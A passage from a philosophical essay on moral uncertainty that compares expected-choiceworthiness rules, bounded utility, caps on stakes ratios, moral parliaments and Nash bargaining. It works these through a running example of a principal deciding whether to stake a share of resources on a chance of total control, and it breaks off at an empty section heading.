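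Baker claims that a defender of MEU tacitly assumes she should ignore MEC, along with every version of MEU whose bound is too high to prevent fanaticism. That assumption needs an argument, especially when far more seems to be at stake if MEC is right. He doesn't claim that she ought to average over these theories instead, since there is no established account of how to choose under this kind of uncertainty. He notes that William MacAskill and four co-authors made a similar case in 2021 about causal and evidential decision theory, which disagree about whether to consider what a choice is evidence for as well as what it causes. They argued that a person should sometimes follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks it less likely to be correct, because more is at stake if it is correct.

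A defender of MEU could object that the scores under the two rules aren't on the same scale. Multiplying U by a thousand would multiply all of MEU's scores by a thousand without changing any of its recommendations. The averaging therefore needs a comparison between decision rules, which may be even harder to justify than one between moral theories. But once a comparison is fixed, the ratio it sets between the two scales hardly matters, because B's score under MEC can always grow enough to make up for it. The defender can therefore avoid the problem this way only by denying that any comparison exists.

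Baker suggests a more promising reply, that no further rule governs uncertainty about decision theory. If someone is unsure which decision theory is true, she simply ought to follow the true one, and if she doesn't know which it is, that's her misfortune. He calls this hard externalism. To use it in defense of MEU, one has to hold four things together:

1. What a person ought to do under moral uncertainty is a question about practical rationality.
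2. The same decision theory applies to uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality.
3. The true decision theory is not fanatical.
4. Hard externalism is correct about decision theory but not about morality.

The fourth claim is awkward, since it means that a person should hedge between moral theories but not between decision theories. One argument for it is that any rule for choosing between rules is also open to doubt, so at some point a person has to apply a rule without settling every doubt about it. But this doesn't explain why she should stop at decision theory, when some philosophers would stop earlier and tell her just to follow the true moral theory.

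A defender of MEC can make the same reply, that if MEC is true, the principal ought to gamble no matter how much she doubts MEC. Hard externalism removes the second objection to MEU, but it gives no reason to think MEU is true. Baker leaves the whole position for future work, which seems right because most of the dispute is over the third claim.

### The gamble under a bounded utility function

In the running example with K at 1,000,000, a 5% share is worth 50,000 on L, a 10% share 100,000 and total control 1,000,000. The result of applying U depends on when the principal applies it. She can apply it to the value of each possible outcome and then average over her chances of winning, or she can first work out each option's expected value on each theory and apply U to that.

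| Option | L, with U applied to outcomes | L, with U applied to expected value | S, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the share | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Stake everything (20% chance) | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Stake half | 100 | 100 | 1 |

If U applies to outcomes, a 10% share and total control are both worth about 100 on L, so L now ranks the sure share above staking everything. The principal's break-even probability is practically 100% at any credence in L. L has in effect become a satiable theory, and it reaches 99% of its maximum at a share of less than 0.03%, while S needs a share of 5%.

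L can still swamp S, but now in the direction of caution. Suppose the principal has 2% credence in L and must choose between a guaranteed 0.05% of all resources and a coin toss for everything. On S, the coin toss is worth fifty times as much as the tiny share. On L, the tiny share is already worth almost 100 and the coin toss only 50. She takes the tiny share, although she is 98% confident in S, on which it is nearly worthless.

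If U applies to expected values, all three options are worth almost exactly 100 on L, so S determines the choice. Even a principal with 99.99% credence in L refuses to stake everything on a 20% chance, because her 0.01% credence in S outweighs the tiny remaining difference on L. Her break-even probability is again almost 100%. If she were certain of L, it would be 10%, because U never changes the order of options on a single theory. A 0.01% doubt about L therefore takes her from accepting fair odds to demanding near certainty, and it's hard to see how any reasonable attitude to risk could have this effect.

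The proposal's wording fits this version better, because choiceworthiness belongs to options, and Baker defines total welfarist consequentialism as the theory on which an option's choiceworthiness is its expected value. The hard externalist defense fits the other version, because it requires the same decision theory for facts and for morality. Applying U to expected values violates that requirement by making the principal cautious about which theory is true but risk-neutral about whether she will win.

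Both versions depend on where the function levels off. The next table replaces 100 with a general bound, so that U(x) = B × tanh(x/B), and gives the break-even probability of a principal with 1% credence in L:

| Bound B | Break-even probability, U applied to outcomes | Break-even probability, U applied to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 10.02% |
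| 1,000,000 | 13% | 10.01% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10.01% | 10.01% |

If the bound is far above L's total stakes, the principal would treat this gamble just as MEC does, because U is still almost a straight line over the whole range from no control to total control. The bound would still protect her from muggers who made large enough promises. To know whether it will also protect her share, she has to know how it compares with K.

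Choices depend on the level of choiceworthiness at which U bends, not on the size of the bound alone, because multiplying U by ten makes the bound ten times larger without changing any choice. That level depends on the common scale between theories. MEU therefore still needs the intertheoretic comparison that MEC needs, as well as a reason to bend the curve at one point on the scale instead of another.

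### Capping the stakes ratio

With a cap, the principal computes K as before, but if it exceeds some limit she uses the limit instead. Range normalization amounts to setting K to 1 in every case, and a cap is more permissive, because it leaves differences in stakes alone until they get too large. These are her break-even probabilities when the true K is 1,000,000:

| Cap on K | 1% credence in L | 10% credence in L | 50% credence in L |
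|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 100 | 55% | 17% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| None | 10.01% | 10.001% | 10.0001% |

At 1% credence in L, the principal stakes everything on a 20% chance only if the cap is above about 800. At 50% credence, she does so under all three caps. The main difference from a bounded utility function is that a cap limits how far L can outweigh S but leaves L linear, so a principal who finds L likely still accepts nearly fair odds. The cap therefore addresses the concern that an improbable theory has too much influence, but once L is probable, it doesn't stop her from risking everything on a 20% chance of success.

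The principal also has to decide which outcomes the ratio covers. L has no maximum value, so its stakes are finite only over a limited set of outcomes, such as shares of the actual future's resources. If she included an outcome with a thousand times as many resources, a cap of 100 would apply to that larger range. The gap between nothing and total control of the actual future would then count for only 0.1 on L, and at 1% credence her break-even probability would rise from 55% to 99.9%. The choice of reference set raises the same problem for equal variance.

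If no theory may have more than a hundred times the stakes of any other, then giving some credence to a third theory on which hardly anything matters, such as Dudeism, also lowers the limit for L. The principal could avoid this problem by measuring the cap against S alone, but she would need a reason to make S the standard.

### What could justify a particular cap?

At 1% credence, the principal refuses the gamble if the cap is 100 but accepts it if the cap is 1,000, so the choice of number needs a justification. The usual grounds for comparing theories do not supply one. If L and S share enough content for the kind of comparison that Tarsney defends, that content fixes K, and a cap below that value overrides what she has good reason to believe. If they don't, she may have no K to cap, and picking a number between 10 and 1,000 means inventing one.

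She might instead claim to know that nothing could matter more than a thousand times as much on one theory as on another. Baker's margin-for-error argument about fanatical theories counts against any exact limit, since her grounds for ruling out a ratio of 1,000 would also have ruled out 999. She may know that some ratios are absurd, but if she can only place the limit somewhere between 100 and 1,000, her break-even probability could be anywhere from 55% to 18%.

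She could instead work backward from the gambles she finds acceptable. If she feels sure that at 1% credence in L she should never give up her share for less than an even chance of everything, she can solve for the cap and get about 124. This makes her choices consistent, and it may be the most honest description of what people who favor a cap are doing. But she then can't use the cap to explain why she should refuse worse odds, because she derived the cap from that judgment. Jacob Ross's method of inferring comparisons between theories from judgments about what to do has the same weakness.

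Uncertainty about the rule is a problem here too. Suppose she is 99% confident that a cap of 100 is correct and 1% confident that no cap is. If she averages over the two possibilities, the effective ratio is about 10,100, and her break-even probability at 1% credence in L falls from 55% to about 11%. She needs either certainty about the cap or something like hard externalism to keep the cap in force.

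### How much would the principal care?

One answer to the question of justification is that the limit comes from the principal herself. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that MEC uses the wrong numbers. It asks how much value a theory assigns to an option, when the question for a rational agent is how much she would want that option if the theory were true. His rule keeps the form of MEC but replaces choiceworthiness with desirability:

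ED(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × d(A | Tᵢ)

Here d(A | Tᵢ) is how strongly she desires option A when she supposes that theory Tᵢ is true. Her desires under each supposition are a compromise between what the theory recommends and whatever else she cares about, including her own interests.

Makins illustrates MEC with a lottery winner who is unsure whether to give the money to an effective malaria charity or to close relatives. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory on which the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10, and 60% credence in a theory on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. MEC favors the charity, 424 to 40. But suppose that, even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, her desire to help her family would be more than half as strong as her desire to fund the charity. Her desires might then be 100 for the charity and 60 for the family on the impartial theory, and 40 for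 the charity and 80 for the family on the other. With these invented figures, giving to the family scores higher, 72 to 64.

Makins's argument rests on the view that decision theory is about instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Someone who would be only moderately moved by a demanding moral theory may deserve moral criticism, but she isn't failing to pursue her ends. MEC is meant for a morally conscientious agent, whose preferences follow the values of whichever theory she is considering. He argues that such conscientiousness is either an unrealistic assumption about people or a requirement that instrumental rationality can't impose.

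Applied to the principal, the proposal can produce any of the results above, depending on what she would want if L were true:

- If the gap between nothing and total control would matter to her 100 times as much as it would if S were true, and her concern would grow in proportion to her share, the effect is a cap of 100. At 1% credence in L, her break-even probability is 55%.
- If her concern would level off, so that she desired a 10% share 80% as much as total control, it behaves more like a bounded utility function. With the same maximum of 100, her break-even probability rises to 90%.
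- If she would care a million times as much, there is no effective bound, and she accepts almost fair odds as before.

So the proposal bounds the stakes only when the principal's concern is bounded. Makins accepts that swamping remains possible for someone with sufficiently extreme desires. He argues that this is much less troubling, because swamping would no longer affect every rational person with some credence in a high-stakes theory, and because someone with such desires should expect them to influence her choices.

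This is a better basis for a cap than picking a number to block fanaticism. It also makes doubts about the limit easier to handle. A principal can't easily rule out that a theory with a million times the usual stakes is true, but she may be able to rule out that she would care a million times as much if it were. This requires her to compare her desires under different suppositions. The philosopher Richard Bradley holds that such comparisons are confused, since a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates her options, not part of what she evaluates. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that going to the beach is more desirable if it's sunny than if it's raining.

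Motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them, raises a further difficulty. Makins can accept a weak version, on which judging an act right provides some motivation that other desires can outweigh. On a strong version, moral judgments override everything else, so the principal's desires on the supposition that L is true would follow L, and the swamping would return. Makins replies that anyone who holds the strong version should not find it strange for a possible high-stakes theory to determine what a person does.

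The proposal helps least when the principal wants to do whatever is morally best, in proportion to how much it matters. If L were true, she would want total control as strongly as L recommends, so her K remains 1,000,000. MacAskill and colleagues designed MEC for exactly this kind of person. If she noticed that her feelings don't grow as fast as the stakes, she might well see this as a defect in her feelings rather than a reason to give L less weight.

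Makins also suggests that his approach avoids the disputes about bounded value functions. It does avoid claiming that value itself is bounded, but a person whose concern is limited still faces the first objection to MEU. If she can't care more about 100,000 than about 10,000, she will choose option B in the earlier table, by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake on the other side. Makins can say that this choice is rational given her desires, but her desires may not reflect everything she believes to be at stake.

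The principal may also be a group whose members would care to very different degrees if L were true. One member's concern might imply a cap of 10 and another's a cap of 1,000. At 1% credence in L, the first would want at least a 92% chance of total control before giving up the group's share, while the second would accept an 18% chance. Even if they agree on how likely each moral theory is, they still need a procedure for deciding whether to gamble.

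## What would a moral parliament choose?

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true could treat the theories like members of a group who bargain and vote when they disagree. He developed the idea with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

The principal imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. If she has 1% credence in the linear theory L and 99% in the satiable theory S, a parliament of 100 has one delegate for L and 99 for S. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Dividing a theory into several versions doesn't change its power, as long as the versions agree about the choice at hand. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they represent one theory or ten versions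 of it with nine delegates each.

L has the same number of delegates whether the stakes ratio K is ten or a million, so enormous stakes alone can't give it control of the parliament. But its delegates can still bargain. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces an early statement of the model, in which a weak theory's delegates can get their way on issues they consider extremely important by giving up influence on others. In its example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, and the utilitarian delegates might let the egoists have their way on nearly everything in return for, say, a regular donation to one cause.

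### Why the delegates expect a lottery

If the option with the most votes always wins, the delegates of a theory with 51% credence can control every decision and have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord consider other methods, such as instant run-off voting, where voters rank the options, and approval voting, where they can support as many as they like. Every voting method has some theoretical defect, but they tentatively prefer proportional-chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals the fraction of votes it receives. If 99 delegates vote to keep the share and one votes to stake everything, the principal has a 1% chance of staking everything.

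Under this rule even a large majority has a reason to make concessions, because every vote for an option it hates adds to that option's chance of winning. But an option that almost nobody supports will sometimes win. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a trick from the early statement. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the parliament then adopts whichever option got the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so the principal can stipulate that they never find out.

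In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of all vertebrates matters, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. The pie is best on her favorite theory, and she thinks the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, although it is the first choice of few delegates.

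### The half stake at 1% credence

In the running example, the principal can keep a sure 10% of all resources, stake everything on a 20% chance of total control, or stake half her claim on a 10% chance. Suppose she has 1% credence in L. S's delegates are indifferent between keeping the share and staking half, but they plan to vote for keeping it, while L's delegate plans to vote for staking everything. If a lottery over the delegates' votes decided the outcome, the expected share, which is what matters on L, would be 10.1%, and the expected value on S would be 0.992 out of 1.

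L's delegate can then offer to vote for staking half if the other 99 do the same. That would raise the expected share and remove the small risk to S, so everyone accepts. Compared with keeping the share, S loses nothing and L's expected share rises from 10% to 14.5%.

If S's delegates already planned to vote for staking half, L's delegate would have no reason to make the offer, because a 99% chance of the half stake and a 1% chance of the full one would give an expected share of 14.56%. The half stake would still get 99 votes and win.

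Other rules reach the same result without delegates. MEC with equal variance over the three options also picks the half stake, and does so until credence in L exceeds 61%. Any rule that rejects an option when another is better on one theory and no worse on the rest will reject keeping the share. If the principal's claim were indivisible, L's delegate would have nothing to offer at 1% credence, and the parliament would keep the share. So part of L's gain comes from the claim being divisible. One advantage of a parliament here is that its delegates can propose new options. If the principal were offered only the sure share and the full gamble, L's delegate would have a reason to ask whether the principal could stake half.

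### Nash's solution, with credences as weights

This agreement was easy because the half stake suited everyone. When the theories are closer in credence, we need to know which bargain the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make this precise by leaving out the voting and treating each theory as a single player in a bargaining problem. They use a version of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The principal chooses the option a that maximizes

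Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected value of option a on theory i, pᵢ is her credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the theory's value at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the players don't agree. Each factor is a theory's gain from agreement, raised to the power of her credence in it. Only options at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory are eligible. Lotteries between options also count as options.

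Rescaling a theory doesn't change the result. If every value on L is a million times larger, so is L's gain from every option. At 1% credence, this multiplies every option's score by 1,000,000^0.01, or about 1.15, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to all of L's values also has no effect, because it cancels when we subtract the disagreement value. The principal therefore doesn't need a common scale, and K drops out of her decision. Dividing a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, since the exponents add up to the original credence.

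She does need a disagreement point. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if the talks failed, such as a strike. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method work well. They consider several:

- Each theory gets the worst value it could get from any available option. They call this the anti-utopia point.
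- The principal draws one theory at random, with probabilities equal to her credences, and follows its first choice. They call this the random dictator point.
- Something outside the bargaining fixes it, such as doing nothing.

### An even split between L and S

Suppose the principal has 50% credence in each theory and the disagreement point is a random draw. She stakes everything if she draws L, but if she draws S she must break a tie, since keeping the share and staking half are equally good on S. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random draw is undefined in such cases and set the problem aside.

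Let S's delegate insist on keeping the whole share. The expected share is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, and the expected value on S is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The half stake alone can't be the agreement, because its expected share of 14.5% is slightly worse on L than the draw. The delegates can instead agree to a lottery that stakes everything with probability t and stakes half otherwise. Its expected share is 0.145 + 0.055t, and its expected value on S is 1 − 0.8t. At equal credence, maximizing the Nash formula is the same as maximizing the product of the two gains:

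(0.055t − 0.005) × (0.4 − 0.8t)

The first factor is positive when t is above 1/11, and the second when t is below 1/2. Their product is largest when t is halfway between these values, at about 0.295. The principal therefore stakes half with a probability of about 70% and everything with a probability of about 30%. Her expected share is 16.1%, compared with 15% without a deal, and her expected value on S is 0.76 instead of 0.6. She has a 13% chance of total control, a 63% chance of ending up with 5%, and a 24% chance of ending up with nothing.

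The result changes if S's delegate breaks the tie in L's favor. Drawing S now means staking half, so the random draw already gives a 50% chance of each stake. The draw's expected share is 17.25% and its expected value on S is 0.6. Any other lottery between the two stakes that is better on one theory is worse on the other, and keeping the share is no better on S than staking half, so bargaining adds nothing to the random draw. S's delegate got 0.76 in the first version only by threatening to keep resources that add no value on S. Carrying out the threat would make nothing worse on S, but it's hard to see why the threat should affect what a morally uncertain person ought to do.

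The other disagreement points give different answers again. The table shows the probability that the principal stakes everything; otherwise she stakes half.

| If the delegates don't agree | 1% credence in L | 50% credence in L | 90% credence in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, with S's delegate keeping the share | 0 | 30% | 89% |
| Random draw, with S's delegate staking half | 1% | 50% | 90% |
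| Each theory gets its worst value from any of the three options | 0 | 9% | 82% |
| Each theory gets its worst value from the two stakes | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| The principal ends up with nothing | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| The principal keeps her share | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the share seems the most natural result of failing to agree, but it gives S a veto. S already has everything it could get, so its delegate has no reason to accept any extra risk, even if the principal has 99% credence in L. (Every acceptable option then scores zero on Nash's formula, and the half stake wins only because it is better on L at no cost to S.)

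Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give one way to narrow the choice. They find it compelling that adding or removing an option that is worse on some theory and no better on any should not affect the decision. In their example, Abdullah is deciding which of four proposals to fund:

| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
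| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

He should decide between the first three options just as he would have if nobody had proposed the migraine research. At equal credence, with each theory's worst value among the first three as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. But if the disagreement point includes the −50 from the migraine research, the solution changes to cash transfers. MEC with equal ranges switches in the same way. Both methods can avoid this switch by leaving out dominated options like the migraine research when setting the disagreement point or the scale.

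In the running example, keeping the share is a dominated option, so this condition counts against the first and third rows of the table, where the possibility of keeping it changes the result. The second and fourth rows satisfy the condition, and in both the probability of staking everything equals the principal's credence in L.

### The odds drop out, and the trick has a cost

If the principal can only keep a sure 10% or take a chance q of total control, the parliament has no useful break-even probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when there are two options, each better on one of two theories, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst value, the Nash solution is the random draw. So at 1% credence in L, she takes the gamble with a probability of 1%, whether q is 11% or 99%. Between these values, the choice under equal variance over the two options doesn't depend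 on q either, but it switches at 50% credence.

Newberry and Ord's trick would replace this small chance of a gamble with a definite refusal, but it can break the bargains it encourages. In the first version of the 50% case, the delegates agree to a 70–30 lottery, so about 70 vote for staking half and 30 for staking everything. The parliament adopts the half stake because it has more votes. L's delegates expected a share of 16.1% from the agreement and get 14.5%, which is less than the 15% they would have expected from the lottery without a bargain. The principal avoids the full gamble only because L's delegates made a concession in return for a 30% chance of it, which they never had.

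If the delegates always bargained to the Nash solution from this disagreement point and voted in those proportions, the half stake would have the most votes until credence in L reached about 62%, almost the same as the 61% threshold under equal variance. The match is partly a coincidence, but it fits Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's view that the bargaining approach and MEC with a statistical scale are closely related.

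### How fanaticism can return

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test the Nash solution on a case of possible fanaticism. Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion per person. She thinks their number more than makes up for her very low credence, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. MEC can support this when the numbers are large enough. The Nash solution with the worst values as the disagreement point would support it only with a probability equal to her tiny credence, however many insects there are.

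This protection depends on the disagreement point. In general, suppose the principal has credence p₁ in a theory that favors option A and a much lower credence p₂ in a theory that favors option B, and that both options are better than the disagreement point on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution picks B outright when

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))]

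The right side is small when disagreement would be terrible on the likely theory and not much worse than the available options on the unlikely one. These invented numbers show how it works:

| | Likely theory (credence 99%) | Unlikely theory (credence 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreement | −1,000 | −1 |

Switching from A to B lowers the likely theory's gain over disagreement from 1,001 to 1,000, a loss of 0.1%, and raises the unlikely theory's gain from 1 to 2. The formula depends on proportional changes in these gains, so the doubling outweighs the 0.1% loss, even with an exponent of 0.01. The ratio of credences, about 0.0101, exceeds the right side of the inequality, 0.002, so the principal chooses B.

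This fanaticism differs from the kind MEC produces. Multiplying all the unlikely theory's values by a million wouldn't help it, because the disagreement value would increase by the same factor. The unlikely theory wins because the likely theory has a very weak bargaining position. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, that makes the result unsurprising but no less objectionable to anyone who dislikes fanaticism.

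An unlikely theory can also largely determine the outcome if disagreement already favors it. Suppose that unless the principal decides, she automatically enters a slightly worse gamble, with a 19% chance of total control and otherwise nothing. L's delegate will then reject any agreement with an expected share below 19%, and the half stake offers only 14.5%. At 1% credence in L, the Nash solution stakes everything with 82% probability. S's delegate accepts because the expected value on S is then 0.34, compared with 0.19 under the automatic gamble. The principal could avoid this by setting the disagreement point differently, but she would need a reason to ignore what would happen if she failed to decide.

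Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash approach is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune to it. They also leave open whether fanaticism is a fault.

### One decision at a time

Delegates can trade influence between decisions only if the parliament considers those decisions together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in commonsense morality. Each cell lists the value on total utilitarianism first and the value on commonsense morality second.

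| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each one, which gives an average result of zero on both theories. If she considers them together, she lets two people die and donates to reduce extinction risk. This is worth 9 on both theories, because each theory is overruled only on the choice where, according to that theory, little is at stake.

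The same thing happens with the two offers used earlier to test equal variance. A coin toss decides whether the principal chooses between a sure 10% and an 11% chance of everything, or between a sure 5% and a 99% chance of everything. If she has equal credence in L and S and calls the parliament after the toss, she gambles with a probability of 50% in either case. Her expected share is 31%, and her expected value on S is 0.775. If the parliament meets before the toss, it can agree to take the sure share in the first case and the gamble in the second, which raises her expected share to 54.5% and her expected value on S to 0.995.

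So the parliament can take into account how important a decision is on a theory, relative to the other decisions being considered, without comparing L's units with S's. But the verdict on a gamble then depends on what else is on the agenda, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count as one of the two main defects of the bargaining approach. In their view, MEC avoids this problem as long as the issues can be evaluated separately on every theory. This is clearest when the scale between the theories is fixed, because a scale computed from the options may also change when Jenny considers her choices together.

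Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma over how much a parliament should decide at once. A parliament that makes one narrow decision at a time can choose a series of actions that is worse according to every theory than another series it could have chosen. It can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as a group of voters can. A parliament that met once to decide everything a person will ever do would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out what it would choose. Newberry and Ord recommend calling the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This is sensible, but it leaves the principal to judge whether the parliament should consider a lottery over control separately from other decisions.

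They also regard intransitivity as almost the price of avoiding fanaticism, since Nick Beckstead had shown that the alternatives are recklessness and timidity.

### Compromises and coin tosses

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. Suppose one option is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, a second is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 on both. MEC will never choose the compromise, whatever the credences and the common scale, because the two extreme options average 5.5 on each theory, so at least one of them has a higher expected choiceworthiness than the compromise. With equal credences and zero as each theory's disagreement value, the compromise has a Nash score of 5, while each extreme scores about 3.2.

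But if the principal can toss a coin between the two extremes, the coin toss scores 5.5 and beats the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that this gives the wrong kind of caution. Maximizing the Nash formula is equivalent to maximizing

Σᵢ pᵢ × log(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)

The logarithm makes the principal averse to risk about which theory is true. But uᵢ is already an average over what might happen in the world, so she is neutral about risk within each theory.

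Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who wants to divide a donation between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. His two theories favor different causes, and on each theory, value rises linearly with the amount given to the cause it favors. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each cause a fraction of the money equal to his credence in the theory that favors it. This split may seem attractive, but the solution is indifferent between it and giving all the money to one cause chosen at random, with those fractions as the probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to let chance decide. A defender could answer that people often have poor intuitions about expected value, so the preference for splitting may be a mistake.

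The difference matters more in a gamble over control. In the first version of the 50% case, the Nash solution leaves the principal with a 24% chance of having nothing. She would consider it equally good to have a guaranteed value of 0.76 on S and the same expected share for L. Bargaining balances the two theories' expected gains, but it gives her no reason to avoid an outcome that is terrible on both.

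Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this insensitivity the other main defect of the bargaining approach. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that the approach was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and that fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree. They were less decided in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. The abstract of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* calls it an open question whether bargaining or MEC with a statistical scale is better.

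### Trading influence across possible universes

Delegates might also trade influence between different ways the world could turn out to be. Such trades would matter most for theories like L, on which far more is at stake if the universe is large. Bostrom introduced the term "astronomical waste" for the opportunities lost by not colonizing the universe. According to LessWrong's *Astronomical Waste* page, he notes that this loss outweighs every other consideration on many theories that add up value linearly. In October 2014, Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that a moral parliament might lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

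Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computations or a number too large to write out in full. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom expects to lose money on the deal, but he accepts it because a dollar can do vastly more good in the large universe.

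The delegates in one person's moral parliament could make the same trade. Dai writes that people once thought unlimited computation might be possible, but the best current guess is that the universe supports only a finite amount. If Dai's delegates had made their deal back then, the ones who care about astronomical waste would now have traded away their influence in the universe that seems to exist. One reason for Dai to act as if they had made the deal comes from updateless decision theory, on which a person follows the policy she would have chosen before getting her evidence.

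In the running example, suppose the principal has equal credence in L and S and doesn't know whether the future's resources will be small or a million times larger. For simplicity, she gets the same offers in either case, and a 5% share is always enough for S. Without a deal, she draws a theory at random, and if she draws S, its delegate keeps the share. The delegates could instead agree to stake half the share if resources are small, and to have a 90% chance of staking all of it if they are large.

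| | Expected share, small universe | Expected share, large universe | Average value on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 15% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Trade | 14.5% | 19.45% | 0.64 |

The trade is better on both theories. If she then learns that the universe is small, she never takes the full gamble, although she still has 50% credence in L. Under MEC, L determines her choice because its stakes in unlikely situations are enormous. In a parliament, those stakes give L's delegates a reason to trade away their influence over the situation she is actually in.

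Some people who replied to Dai questioned whether the delegates should make such a deal. One commenter argued that they should prefer agreements that depend on later discoveries, since they might regret an unconditional transfer of power. Someone answered that both sides would support the trade anyway, even though it would no longer depend on those discoveries if the future turned out to be short. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power whatever happens, and Tom's will give up power in the near term to have more of it in an open-ended future. Another commenter doubted that one person could keep both sides of the bargain. If the universe turned out to be large, human nature might prevent her from working much harder for the long term than she already does, and the egoist delegates would then have benefited from a promise they could not keep.

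Dai admitted that the puzzle was a reason to be more skeptical of the moral parliament. But forbidding trades may lead a person to choose an option that is no better on any of her theories, and worse on some, than another available option. According to another reply, this is related to the problem of time. A parliament that meets separately for each decision misses mutually beneficial trades, while one that settles everything at the start would need to agree on a plan for every way the person's moral credences might later change, weighted by probability, which would be even harder to apply.

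Several years later, another reply proposed a different repair, meant to stop a decision-maker's outdated evidence from governing her present choices. She would be bound only by the deals her delegates would have made in the past if they had known the empirical facts she knows now. If she knows that the universe is small, L's delegates would never have given up influence there in return for influence in a large one, so she can ignore the trade. But then neither theory can count on the gains in the table that made the trade worthwhile, because the delegates can foresee, while she is still uncertain, that she will cancel the agreement once she learns the size of the universe.

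In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument for honoring the deal, and in that case suggests looking for sources of value much larger than anything this universe can offer.

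## What if each theory is given its share of the resources?

A moral parliament has to make one decision about the principal's whole claim. If the claim can be divided, she could instead give each theory a share and use that share as the theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with Jane, who is about to give away her fortune. One of her two moral theories recommends paying for deworming pills for children far away, and the other recommends supporting local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that Jane should split the money in proportion to her credences. They call the general principle Proportionality, under which someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

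MEC supports such a split only by coincidence. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good for deworming as for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a common scale, each dollar she moves from soup kitchens to deworming raises expected choiceworthiness, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming.

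Large donors split their money. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention Open Philanthropy, the funder through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna planned to give away billions of dollars. It divides its grants among several "worldviews", which combine moral and factual assumptions. This shows that people find the idea of splitting attractive but doesn't show that it is right, and the three philosophers admit that not everyone finds it intuitive. They also admit that Jane's case is easy because the two charities don't interfere with each other.

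### From fixed shares to a marketplace

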